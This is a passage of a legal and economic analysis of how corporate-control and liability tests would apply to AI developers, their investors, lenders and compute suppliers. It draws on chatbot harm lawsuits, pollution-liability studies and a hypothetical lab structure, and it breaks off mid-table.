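Both judgments concerned whether English courts could hear the case, and neither held a parent liable. They show that a claim of this kind is arguable in England and what evidence would support it. Claimants who establish a duty must still prove that the parent was careless and that its carelessness caused their losses.

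The English approach would hold AI parent companies responsible in more situations than the American one. Suppose a parent company writes a safety policy for all its subsidiaries, and the policy omits any test for whether a chatbot encourages violence. Under *Bestfoods*, writing general policies is ordinary oversight. In England, the same policy might contain a "systemic error" that gives the parent a duty to people injured by the chatbot's users.

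### Power over technical functioning

The definition of "operator" in the European Union's *Directive 2004/35/CE of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), on environmental damage, comes closest to describing an outsider who controls equipment that someone else runs. It covers anyone who "operates or controls the occupational activity". Member states may extend it to anyone who has been delegated "decisive economic power over the technical functioning of such an activity", including permit holders.

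This resembles "decisive influence" in competition law, but the power is over an activity rather than a company's strategy. An investor that could block OpenAI's budget might have decisive influence over the company without any say in the technical functioning of a training run. A contractor that ran the whole cluster for a developer, and decided when to stop a run or restart it from an earlier version, might have the technical power without owning any shares in the developer. Compute suppliers are harder to classify. Microsoft can refuse to provide machines, but that is not the same as directing how a training run works. Because the directive refers to delegated power, a supplier would probably not qualify just because a developer cannot do without it.

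Licences would make the operator easier to identify. If AI developers needed a licence to release a model, as Senator Schiff's bill proposes, a rule like this one could make the licence holder liable without a court having to determine who gave the orders.

The directive is a poor guide to compensation, however. Winter, Jans and colleagues recount in *Weighing up the EC Environmental Liability Directive* that the drafters changed it at a late stage from a civil-law scheme into one under which public authorities make polluters restore the environment. People who suffer injuries or financial losses must rely on other laws. The definition therefore shows that legislators can attach duties to technical power, but it doesn't show that a patient or bystander could sue whoever holds that power.

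### Google and Character.AI

The fullest American ruling on whether an outside company can be liable for an AI product came in a lawsuit over the chatbot app Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

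Google did not own Character Technologies, but the two had close ties. The company's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that November the two left to start Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the company with cloud services in return for a convertible note. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to the company's model. Google also gave up the note and hired back the founders and several key employees.

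In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At that stage, the judge had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true and decide whether they would support a claim. Garcia had two main theories against Google, and neither required her to show that Google controlled Character Technologies as a company.

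| Theory | What Garcia would have to prove | What she alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Google made a component | Its component was defective and caused the harm, or it took a substantial part in integrating the component, and this made the product defective and caused the harm | Google staff invented and first built the underlying model, and Google contributed intellectual property, AI technology and the chips that the app needed |
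| Google aided and abetted a wrong | It actually knew of the wrong and gave substantial help | Google's own researchers had documented LaMDA's dangers, and Google tailored its cloud services to the company's needs |

The judge allowed both theories to proceed, with some limits. Google would not be a component manufacturer merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. Generic business services would not count as substantial help either. The judge distinguished Google's services from those in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about social media services that terrorists had used in the same way as everyone else. Garcia alleged that Google had offered its services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to Character Technologies.

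The evidence that Google knew of the dangers is the weaker part of the reasoning. Google's reports concerned LaMDA, and Character Technologies released its app more than a year after Google had refused to release that model. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that either company might have fixed the problems in the meantime, and that the judge could not consider evidence of this so early in the case. It is also uncomfortable that the main evidence against Google was its research into the dangers, which had led it to hold LaMDA back.

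Goldman, a law professor, also fears that any company supplying a model for someone else's product could become strictly liable for whatever the product does. Developers might then refuse to let others build on their models. Goldman probably overstates the ruling, because a supplier whose component is not itself defective is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product. But the judge treated access to chips and cloud infrastructure as support for the claim that Google took such a part, and nearly every AI developer rents both. If renting out machines were enough, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would all be component manufacturers for much of the industry. A better reading is that the cloud services mattered in combination with the model Google had allegedly built.

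Google denied the basis of both theories. It told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reports that Google also said it had only a licence and no ownership stake. That is a good answer to a claim based on owning the company, but not to one based on supplying a defective part.

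Veil piercing came up only for the founders, who did not live in Florida. Garcia argued that the court had jurisdiction over them because they and their company were effectively the same person. She needed facts showing that they dominated the company, used it for an improper purpose and thereby caused the injury. She alleged that they had personally written much of the model's code, set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, and then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". The judge gave her 90 days to gather evidence on jurisdiction and let the founders renew their objection afterwards. This kept the founders in the case for the time being but did not pierce the veil.

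On negligence, the judge treated all the defendants together. In a passage that Goldman quotes, the judge wrote that by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk of harm that they were "in a position to control". This is control of an activity, but the judge did not explain there how Google could have controlled a separate company's release of the app. Evidence at a trial might have shown whether it could.

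The case did not go to trial. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, but did not disclose the terms. A settlement is a contract and sets no precedent. Google may have thought it would lose, or it may have wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial it expected to win. The May 2025 ruling does not bind other courts, but other plaintiffs can still use it as one trial judge's view of what they need to allege.

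### A defendant with little left to pay

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

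That is little more than 1% of what Google paid in 2024 for a licence and the right to hire the company's best people. The two prices are for different things, and a young company can fail for many reasons besides lawsuits. Still, the sequence shows how another company can obtain much of a developer's value while the developer keeps the liabilities. Character.AI's value lay mostly in its founders' expertise and its model. Google obtained the use of both without buying the company, so it did not automatically take on the company's debts.

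Anyone with an unpaid claim against Character.AI will have to share its remaining assets with its other creditors. The company says the service will keep running under its new owner, but a buyer in an American bankruptcy sale can often take the assets free of earlier claims. In that case, the new owner would not have to compensate users hurt before the sale, and Character.AI could pay them little. Whether they receive full compensation or almost none could then depend on a legal theory under which Google is liable. The need for a solvent defendant is a motive for suing Google, but it has no bearing on whether Google did anything wrong.

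### Microsoft and the release of GPT-4o

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. On 11 December, the executor of Adams's estate, First County Bank, sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and 20 unnamed employees and investors in a California state court. The lawsuit accuses Microsoft of taking part in one particular decision. It was the first case against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

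The estate alleges that GPT-4o was a more dangerous version of ChatGPT and that Microsoft reviewed and approved its 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", according to Fortune (2025). The estate also alleges that Altman personally overrode safety objections. Microsoft did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

If the allegation is true, Microsoft's shareholding and board rights hardly matter. A person who works only for Microsoft and approves OpenAI's release cannot be acting as an OpenAI officer or employee, so a court applying *Bestfoods* would look at what that person did. An English judge would ask whether Microsoft had supervised or advised on the release. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy, but that would not answer either question, because a company can approve one product without running the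 business that makes it.

Whether Microsoft controlled the release of GPT-4o depends on what "approved" means. Microsoft would have had control only if it had a contractual right to stop the model from reaching the public. It may have decided only whether to offer the model to its own customers, which would have affected Azure but not the version of ChatGPT that Soelberg used. Or OpenAI may have asked for Microsoft's opinion and been free to ignore it. Either of these last two arrangements might still support a weaker claim that Microsoft knew about the rushed testing and helped anyway, which resembles the aiding and abetting theory in Garcia's case.

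Naming unidentified investors as defendants takes the estate little effort, since plaintiffs in California can add the real names later. Including them does not suggest that a shareholder can be liable just for investing. The estate would have to identify an investor and prove what that investor did.

A federal judge has since ruled in a related case but did not decide who was responsible. Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI and Altman separately, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that case or suspend it until the state-court Adams case ended. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused. He doubted that the Adams case would resolve the federal one, because the design that leads a user to harm someone else might not be the one that leads a user to suicide, and OpenAI's knowledge of the two risks might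 differ. Even a finding that a company controlled the release of GPT-4o would therefore not settle its liability for every death connected with the model.

### How the Florida complaints plead control

Florida's attorney general sued five OpenAI companies and Altman in a state court on 1 June 2026, under the state's consumer protection law and public nuisance law. Six weeks later, Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall, who were wounded in the shooting at Florida State University, filed separate federal lawsuits against Altman and six OpenAI companies. None of these complaints names Microsoft as a defendant, although Askins describes it as a large investor and a partner in developing and deploying OpenAI's products.

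The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) describes a separate connection to ChatGPT for each defendant, mainly to explain why a Florida court has jurisdiction.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Kind of connection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Governs the group, sets its subsidiaries' policies and objectives, and publishes the specifications for how its models should behave | Control of the entity, and some control of the activity |
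| OpenAI Group PBC | Builds, markets and distributes ChatGPT | Control of the activity |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Develops and commercialises ChatGPT and manages subscriptions | Control of the activity |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the core intellectual property and profits from it | Ownership of an asset |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Is the direct parent of OpenAI OpCo and benefits from its work | Ownership of a company |
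| Sam Altman | Personally directs design, safety policies and deployment, and chooses which features go into production | Personal conduct |

The case against OpenAI Global is the weakest if this is all that Florida can prove, because limited liability protects a company that only owns another and profits from it. For the Foundation, setting general objectives is ordinary oversight under *Bestfoods*, but specifying what a chatbot should refuse to discuss is much closer to running the product. *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that the specification of May 2024 and its later revisions weakened earlier safeguards. It says in one passage that the Foundation is responsible for publishing such documents, and in another that the OpenAI defendants published this one together. If the Foundation's own staff wrote the rules, it might be directly liable for them. If the Group's staff wrote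 them and the Foundation only put its name on them, an American court would have less reason to hold the Foundation responsible, though an English court might ask whether it had claimed to supervise.

At the start of a lawsuit, it may be enough to describe all the companies as jointly responsible. Google and the founders objected that Garcia's complaint lumped the defendants together, but the judge accepted the complaint because it alleged that all of them took part in the same conduct and gave them adequate notice of the claims. Injured people therefore do not have to know how a group is organised internally before they can obtain its documents. At trial, they would need evidence against each company.

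Askins's seven claims rely on different kinds of control. Her negligent entrustment claim, for example, is that the defendants could and should have suspended the gunman's account. Whoever runs the service has that power, and it would be very hard to attribute to a passive investor. Another claim is that OpenAI publicly promised to develop AI safely and then developed it carelessly. This resembles the English rule on parent companies that claim to supervise their subsidiaries.

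Her product liability claim fits a hosted model less well. She alleges, using the traditional formula, that the product was defective when it left the defendants' control. ChatGPT never really left OpenAI's control, since the company could change the model, read conversations and close accounts throughout the months the gunman used it. A court will have to judge the defect at some other moment, perhaps when OpenAI released the model or when ChatGPT gave each answer.

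An officer who personally commits a wrong can generally be liable for it alongside the company, so the claims against Altman do not depend on veil piercing. Askins names him in her four negligence claims but not in her claims for strict product liability or aiding and abetting, and she does not currently seek punitive damages from him. The distinction makes sense because strict liability falls on those who supply a product, while negligence depends on what a person did or failed to do.

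She alleges, on information and belief, that Altman helped overrule safety concerns to speed up releases. More specifically, she alleges that he told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, and that he told a colleague in 2023 that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety approval. Both examples concern models older than GPT-4o, whose release in May 2024 is central to her account. They may show how Altman treated safety reviews, but they do not prove that he made the decisions about the model the gunman used. *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the second complaint, adds another injured person but repeats her allegations about who controlled ChatGPT, so it provides no further evidence on that point.

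## How do companies respond when liability follows control?

Liability rules can change how companies behave before any harm occurs. A parent company or lender that is liable because it controls another company has a reason to make that company safer. But it may instead give up the powers that count as control, or leave the dangerous work to a company with few assets to lose. Economists have measured some of these responses in polluting industries, because the US changed its tests of control over polluters twice in the 1990s.

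### Parents after *Bestfoods*

Until 1998, a parent company's liability for pollution at a subsidiary's plant depended on where the plant was. Some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it had the ability to control its subsidiary. Others required actual control, such as involvement in the subsidiary's daily business. The rest held a parent liable only if there were grounds to pierce the corporate veil. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as an operator only if it runs the polluting plant itself. The ruling greatly reduced parents' exposure in about half the country and changed little elsewhere.

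Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They collected plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. Plants in the veil-piercing regions served as the comparison group. For each chemical at each plant, they estimated this equation:

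log(1 + pounds put into the ground) = β × *Bestfoods* + plant effect + parent-year effect + chemical-year effect + error

*Bestfoods* equals 1 from 1999 onwards for plants in the affected regions and 0 otherwise. The plant effect removes permanent differences between plants. The parent-year effect compares plants with others under the same owner in the same year, so company-wide cost-cutting would not distort the result. The chemical-year effect removes national changes in the use of each chemical. β measures how much more pollution rose at the affected plants than at the others. The estimates of β ranged from 0.047 to 0.086, or roughly 5–9%.

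| Outcome | Change at affected plants, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Toxic waste put into the ground | Up 5–9% |
| The same, where the parent is publicly traded | Up about 17% |
| The same, at plants with no parent company | No detectable change |
| Toxic releases into air and water | No detectable change |
| Changes to the production process that reduce pollution | Down 15–17%, with some estimates as high as 35% |
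| Production and employment | No clear change |
| Likelihood of a high-risk credit score | Up about 23%, or one percentage point |

Akey and Appel (2021) kept the 5–9% estimate when they published the study in the *Journal of Finance*. The figure covers only waste in the ground, which is CERCLA's main concern. Plants without a parent company showed no change, which is good evidence that the ruling caused the increase, because a local recession or a change in public opinion would have affected those plants too.

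The affected subsidiaries seem to have kept production about the same but done less to make it cleaner. The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit and from parents in financial difficulty. One would expect this, since a parent's liability matters most when its subsidiary can't pay.

This result suggests a problem with making liability follow control of an activity. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent company can refuse to pay for cleaner equipment and leave waste disposal to the plant's staff without becoming an operator. The parent of an AI developer could similarly cut the budget for safety tests and leave the staff to decide which ones to drop. But Akey and Appel did not observe who made the spending decisions at each plant, so the parents' part in them is an inference.

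The study also gives little support to the broadest test, which made a parent company liable if it was merely able to control its subsidiary. Pollution rose by similar amounts where courts had used this test and where they had required actual control. If the broader test had been especially effective at limiting pollution, abolishing it should have led to a larger increase.

### Leaving dangerous work to small companies

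Companies can also avoid liability by having other firms do the dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company facing claims for such diseases has a strong incentive to outsource the dangerous stage of production. A small supplier may own too little to pay compensation, or may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins found that greater exposure to liability encouraged small firms to enter a wide range of hazardous industries.

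Later work by Alberini and Austin, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, casts doubt on part of this finding. They compared pollution accidents in American states with and without strict liability, under which a polluter pays even if it was not careless. After allowing for the possibility that a state's accidents had influenced its choice of law, they found that accidents were less frequent and less severe under strict liability. Existing small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without the number of small firms growing, and a count of new firms would miss that change.

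A small company is unlikely to take over frontier training because it could not afford the compute. Deployment is easier to hand over, since a company with few assets can rent a model or download published weights and sell a risky service built on them. Character.AI somewhat resembles this pattern because its founders left Google after the company refused to release LaMDA. But they chose to leave, and there is no good evidence that Google wanted someone else to take the risk.

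### When lenders could become liable

Lenders have no votes, so their liability depends on whether influence over a borrower's money counts as control. CERCLA has always exempted a lender that holds a mortgage or similar right over a polluted plant mainly to protect its loan, provided the lender does not participate in the plant's management. In 1985 a Pennsylvania court interpreted participating in management as participating in daily operations. On that reading, a lender could give financial advice and set financial conditions without losing the exemption.

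*United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, made lenders much less certain of their legal position. Fleet Factors, a finance company, had lent money to Swainsboro Print Works, a Georgia cloth printer, and taken its plant as security. The printer closed in 1981. Three years later the EPA found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos at the plant, and it spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them.

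The court held that a lender could be liable without making any decisions about waste, if its role in the borrower's financial management was so broad that it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose." The judges expected this to make borrowers more careful, because lenders would inspect waste systems before lending, charge more if the systems were poor, and require proper treatment as a condition of further credit.

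The ruling was less severe than this test sounds. The court allowed lenders to monitor borrowers and take part in occasional financial decisions, and it found nothing wrong with Fleet's conduct while the printer was operating. But according to the government, after the plant closed Fleet decided when to lay off employees, told the company where to ship its goods, and controlled access to the site. Fleet might have been liable for some of that even under a test requiring actual participation.

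Another appeals court soon took the opposite view in *Bergsoe*, holding that only a creditor's actions counted, not its unused rights. This disagreement worried banks because a bank can normally lose little more than the amount it lent, but a cleanup could cost far more (Erdevig, 1991, *Lenders and environmental policies*).

Lenders told Congress that they would have to lend less. Multinational Monitor (1991) quotes Charles Mitschow, a regional bank president speaking for the American Bankers Association, who warned that small businesses in particular would struggle to borrow. American Banker's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* reports preliminary results from the association's survey, in which 63% of the 7,041 lenders that replied had rejected loan applications because of environmental fears.

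That percentage is a poor measure of how much lending fell. The association was campaigning for an exemption, and a bank that had turned down one application counted the same as one that had turned down hundreds. The complaint has some independent support, because manufacturers with higher environmental risk had more trouble borrowing the full amount they wanted. But banks might reasonably have refused some of them anyway, since a large cleanup bill may leave a borrower unable to repay its loan.

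The EPA tried to protect lenders with a regulation in 1992, but an appeals court struck it down two years later. Congress restored the protection on 30 September 1996, as Shearman & Sterling's *Congress Provides Relief to Lenders and Fiduciaries From Environmental Cleanup Liability* (1996) explains. Under the amended definition in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a lender must actually participate in management to be liable. The ability to influence the plant, or an unused right to control it, is not enough.

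A lender can still become liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs most of the plant's operations. But it may inspect the plant, put environmental conditions in the loan, give advice that protects its money, and require the borrower to deal with a leak. So the 1996 law removed a careful lender's risk of becoming liable just for monitoring the plant, but it also removed much of the lender's reason to monitor it.

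### What happened after the 1996 law

Before the reform, lenders to plants in the Eleventh Circuit faced the broad *Fleet Factors* test, so the new law gave them the most relief. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) compares plants there with plants in the rest of the country. After 1996, on-site pollution at the Eleventh Circuit plants rose 13.7% relative to the others, and these plants were 17.54% more likely to commit at least one environmental violation. Pollution-reducing changes to production fell 36.64%. Production and wages did not change significantly, and employment rose 2.08%.

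Bellon concludes that lenders had been pressing borrowers to be more careful and stopped when they no longer faced the same liability. Consistent with this, pollution rose more at companies that were heavily indebted or closer to bankruptcy, over which lenders have more power. The size of the effect is less certain. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), a later version of the study, estimates that investment in abatement technology fell by 14.7%.

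The later version also examines lending itself, for which the 2021 version lacked good data. Lenders facing more liability offered loans on less favourable terms, and they may have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers more closely. Both the Eleventh Circuit and the banks therefore seem to have been partly right, since liability gave lenders a reason to demand better conduct, but borrowers paid for it. The small effects on production suggest that existing plants could bear the cost, but these figures would not include any business that never opened because it couldn't get a loan.

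Creditors may also press a company to be careful even when nobody accuses them of controlling it. A 2008 ruling, *Apex Oil*, made it harder for companies in bankruptcy to escape certain cleanup duties, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that bond prices then fell and borrowing became more expensive for companies close to bankruptcy that released chemicals covered by those duties. These companies also polluted less, whether or not any creditor had power over a plant.

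AI developers have large creditors too. Broadcom, for example, would have a strong reason to care about safety at Anthropic if victims' claims were paid before the notes it holds. A bank can hire an engineer to count leaking drums and estimate the cost of removing them, but an AI developer's creditor would find it much harder to judge whether a new model might help someone plan an attack, or how much compensation the developer would then owe. Creditors that can't measure the danger might charge every developer more, which would give no developer a reason to become safer.

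### Keeping an entity out of the accounts

Companies have also rearranged their contracts to avoid meeting the accounting definition of control. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with large debts hidden in separate entities, the American accounting standard-setter introduced FIN 46. The original rule generally required whoever bore most of an entity's expected losses to include that entity in their own financial statements.

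This affected banks that sponsored conduits, which borrow for short periods to buy loans and other debts. Some banks responded by selling outside investors a small note that absorbed most of a conduit's expected losses. If a conduit had $5 billion of assets and expected losses of $4 million, an investor who agreed to bear the first $3 million of losses could become responsible for consolidating all $5 billion. The bank could then leave the conduit's debts out of its own accounts while still managing the conduit and promising to lend it money in an emergency.

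The conduits show that a company can easily avoid a test based on one measurable share of the risk. In 2009 the American rules began to give much more weight to power over the entity's main activities. Giving up that power is harder for a bank than selling a few million dollars of expected losses, because the bank would have to let someone else run the conduit.

The IASB completed its review of IFRS 10 in 2022 and concluded that the standard was working as intended. This is mildly reassuring, but the review did not measure how often companies had changed their contracts to avoid consolidation. An accountant can see that a company lacks control under its current contract but may not know whether the company gave up some power to avoid consolidation.

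A company that keeps a data centre's debts out of its accounts by avoiding consolidation can still run its models there with great care. But if lawmakers made legal responsibility depend on consolidation, companies would have another reason to write contracts like those of the banks.

### AI deals without shares or votes

No one seems to have studied yet how AI developers respond to rules that base liability on control. The main laws are so recent that there has been little time to do so, and economists would also need better data. The EPA records how much of each chemical a plant releases every year, but no public register shows how many safety tests each developer skipped or how much harm its models caused.

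The pollution studies therefore show that companies can respond strongly to a change in the definition of control, but not how much AI safety spending would change. Cleaner equipment often has a fixed cost that doesn't affect how much a factory produces, whereas a longer safety test can delay a model and the revenue it would earn. AI developers might therefore resist longer tests more strongly than factory owners would resist cleaner equipment. But an unsafe release can quickly damage a developer's reputation with customers, while waste buried behind a factory may go unnoticed for years.

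In some AI deals, a company gets much of another's value without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also got a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, but bought no shares. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still treated the deal as a merger it could review, but cleared it that September because the CMA did not expect a substantial loss of competition.

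The Inflection case shows that a merger authority can look past the form of a transaction, but the CMA's finding did not make Microsoft responsible for Inflection's earlier conduct. Inflection continued as a separate company with its own debts, as Character.AI did after its deal with Google.

Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, which makes AI coding software. It reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, but took no stake in the company. Days later another developer, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained, including the product and the brand. A customer with a complaint about an older version of the software would normally have to pursue the company Cognition bought, even though some of the software's designers had moved to Google.

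Microsoft and Google may have had reasons other than avoiding liability for these deals. Hiring a team is faster than buying a company, and the buyer doesn't have to take products or staff it doesn't want. But if responsibility for a company's past conduct transferred only when the company was bought, a buyer could avoid that responsibility by licensing the technology and hiring the team instead.

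Investors can also give up formal influence while keeping their financial interest. Microsoft, for example, gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while the CMA was looking into the partnership. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made good progress. Regulatory pressure may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Other investors accept passive terms from the start. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that normally carry no votes. In June 2025, Meta took a non-voting stake of about 49% in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Passive terms can also help in foreign-investment review, because even an investor with 20% may not have control if it irrevocably promises not to interfere.

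An investor that gives up its votes can still have influence, as Microsoft's position at OpenAI showed. If liability depended only on votes and board seats, an investor that also supplied compute could avoid liability by giving up both, and still pressure the company by threatening to withhold compute.

Even when an investor is truly passive, the effect on safety depends on how it would have used its power. Giving up that power prevents an investor from voting for an early release, but also from insisting on more testing. Liability based on involvement in safety decisions creates a similar problem, because a cautious investor might protect itself by never asking for the test results.

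## What does each test say about the same AI system?

Merger authorities, accountants and courts have mostly examined different companies, so it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the definitions or the facts. Applying every definition to one invented case, which loosely resembles OpenAI's arrangements, makes the effect of the definitions easier to see.

- Lab L, an American company, trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 computing operations. It sells access to the model in the US, the UK and the EU.
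- Foundation F owns 20% of L and appoints all of L's directors.
- Investor M, a cloud company, owns 27% of L but has no board seat. Every customer reaches the model through M's servers. M also has a long licence to the model and a share of L's revenue.
- Fund S, the only foreign party, owns 13% of L and can veto the dismissal of its chief executive.
- Company D owns the data centre where L trains its models. Lender B owns 80% of D and L owns 20%. L directs the use of the data centre and guarantees its value.
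- Company U trained L's model further, with L's permission, using 40% of the original compute. It sells the result under its own name.

Some results depend on facts not in this outline, so we assume that employees and small investors hold the other 40% of L, that each share carries one vote on everything except the choice of directors, and that every deal is large enough for the authorities to review. L had revenue of $400 million last year.

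### Control of the lab

Under EU merger law, F has sole control of L because it can appoint more than half of the board. In the UK, F has de facto control, a level above material influence, because the directors it appoints can determine L's policy even though F has only a fifth of the votes.

M is the largest shareholder but could not win a contested vote alone. Even if none of the small shareholders voted, F and S together would outvote it by 33 to 27. M has no veto over strategy either, so only L's dependence on its servers could give it decisive influence. Long-term contracts combined with a shareholding, which M has, can in exceptional cases turn dependence into control. M could cut off L's customers, but it could not easily use that power to choose L's budget or managers, and cutting them off would also lose M its share of the revenue. M therefore probably lacks control in the EU, though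 this is doubtful.

In the UK, M clearly has material influence. The CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI despite holding almost no votes, and M has a similar commercial position as well as 27% of the shares.

The definitions differ most over S. In the EU, S probably lacks control. A veto over the appointment and dismissal of senior managers usually gives decisive influence, but S can block only the dismissal of one manager. F's directors can overrule the chief executive on the budget and choose a successor if the chief executive resigns. In the UK, S probably has material influence because it can affect who runs L, although the CMA has rarely found such influence with a stake below 15%.

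Under the American foreign-investment test, S almost certainly controls L. S resembles the 9% investor in CFIUS's regulation, who could veto the dismissal of senior executives, among other things. S's veto is narrower, but it covers the most senior executive. The regulation in the eCFR also refers to special treatment for holdings of 10% or less that are solely for passive investment, but S would not qualify because it holds more than 10% and has a say in who runs the company.

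S's control could also affect L's own investments. CFIUS treats a company as foreign if a foreign person can control it, so it might review L's next purchase of an American business.

The other parties are American, so the test doesn't apply to them. If M were foreign, CFIUS would have reason to look closely at its hosting contract. One of the ten important matters in the regulation is whether a company fails to perform its significant contracts, and M could make L break its promises to customers by switching off M's servers.

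Under IFRS 10, F's right to appoint the directors gives it power over L's research and budget, and its 20% stake gives it variable returns. F can use that power to affect those returns, and nobody can remove it, so it doesn't look like an agent acting for the other shareholders.

S's veto is the main obstacle to treating F as the controller, because the IASB counts dismissing key managers as a decision about relevant activities. The veto would not matter if it were only protective. One could argue that it is, because boards rarely dismiss a chief executive, but a dismissal can also be part of the ordinary running of a company. F probably has control because its directors still decide everything else, but accountants could reasonably disagree.

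M does not control L under IFRS 10. L's reliance on M's servers suggests that M is more than a passive investor. The revenue share suggests the same if M's share of L's returns is much larger than its share of the votes. But without other rights, these facts are not enough to give M power over L. S's veto does not give S power either, even if it prevents F from controlling L.

### Control of the data centre

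B owns 80% of D, which normally gives it sole control under EU merger law. L would have control only if its right to direct the use of the data centre also gave it power over D's management, for instance through a very long lease of the whole business. In the UK, B has legal control and L has material influence, because L owns 20% of D and D depends on L as a customer and guarantor.

IFRS 10 may give the opposite result. An investor with most of the votes has no power if somebody else, who is not its agent, has the right to direct the relevant activities. If the way L uses the data centre is what most affects D's returns, L controls D and must add all of D's debts to its own accounts.

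But if L pays the same rent however it uses the machines, B would be more likely to have control, because financing, reletting or selling the site may then matter more to D's returns. L's guarantee does not settle who has control, just as Meta's did not at Hyperion. L seems slightly more likely to have control because it directs the use of the whole site, but the rent terms could change that.

### A fine for the lab

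Suppose L fixes prices with another developer and the European Commission fines it. L is liable as the company that broke the rules. F holds neither all the shares nor all the votes, so the Commission would have to prove that F exercised decisive influence over L, as it did with Goldman Sachs after Prysmian's flotation. F would probably share the fine, because its appointment of the whole board would be strong evidence of that influence, especially if the directors reported back to F.

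M and S are probably not liable for L's price-fixing. M has no veto, unlike Toshiba in its joint venture, and S has one that may never have affected L's conduct. The Commission would have a better case against S if S had used its veto to keep a chief executive whom the board wanted to dismiss over the price-fixing.

D could be liable only if it belonged to the same economic unit as L and its own business had a link to the cartel. That is unlikely because L owns only a fifth of D. U is an independent business, and having L's permission to modify a model does not make U part of L's unit.

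### Duties concerning the model

Both L and U are frontier developers under California's SB 53. L used three times the threshold of 10^26 operations, and U used 40% of L's amount, or 1.2 × 10^26. If L had used 2 × 10^26, U's 40% would have been 8 × 10^25, below the threshold, and U's status would have been uncertain.

L initiates the training run, because the directors who approve it act as L's board. Appointing those directors does not by itself make F a developer. M serves the model to customers and D supplies machines, but neither trains it.

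L's status as a large developer is less certain, because its revenue of $400 million is below the $500 million threshold and SB 53 does not define the control that would make another company L's affiliate. Suppose F has almost no revenue while M and S have billions. If a court used IFRS 10, L would probably remain below the threshold. Under the CFIUS definition, S's revenue would make L large, and under the UK's material influence test, M's revenue would too. A court is unlikely to choose either broad definition, but the statute does not rule them out.

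Under the EU AI Act, L is the provider of a general-purpose model presumed to pose systemic risk. U is the provider of the modified model because its modification used more than a third of the original compute. M is probably not a provider while it only hosts L's model. If M used its licence to sell an assistant under its own name, it would be the provider of that assistant.

L also has "manufacturer's control" of its model under the Product Liability Directive because it can supply updates. The definition includes updates supplied through a third party, so L has control even though M owns the servers. U is the manufacturer of its own version because it sells that version under its name. Someone injured by U's version could also claim against L if the defect was in the original model. L might also be liable for a defect that U introduced, because L authorised the modification.

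M's liability under the Directive is uncertain. A digital service can count as a component of a product if the product needs it to perform some of its functions, and nobody can use L's model without M's servers. M might therefore be liable for a defect in its hosting, but that would not make it liable for the model's answers.

In the table, a question mark means the result is doubtful. "(D)" means control of the data-centre company rather than the lab. A dash means the test does not apply because the party is American.

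| Test | F | M | S | L | B | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU merger control | Yes | No? | No? | No? (D) | Yes? (D) | No | No |
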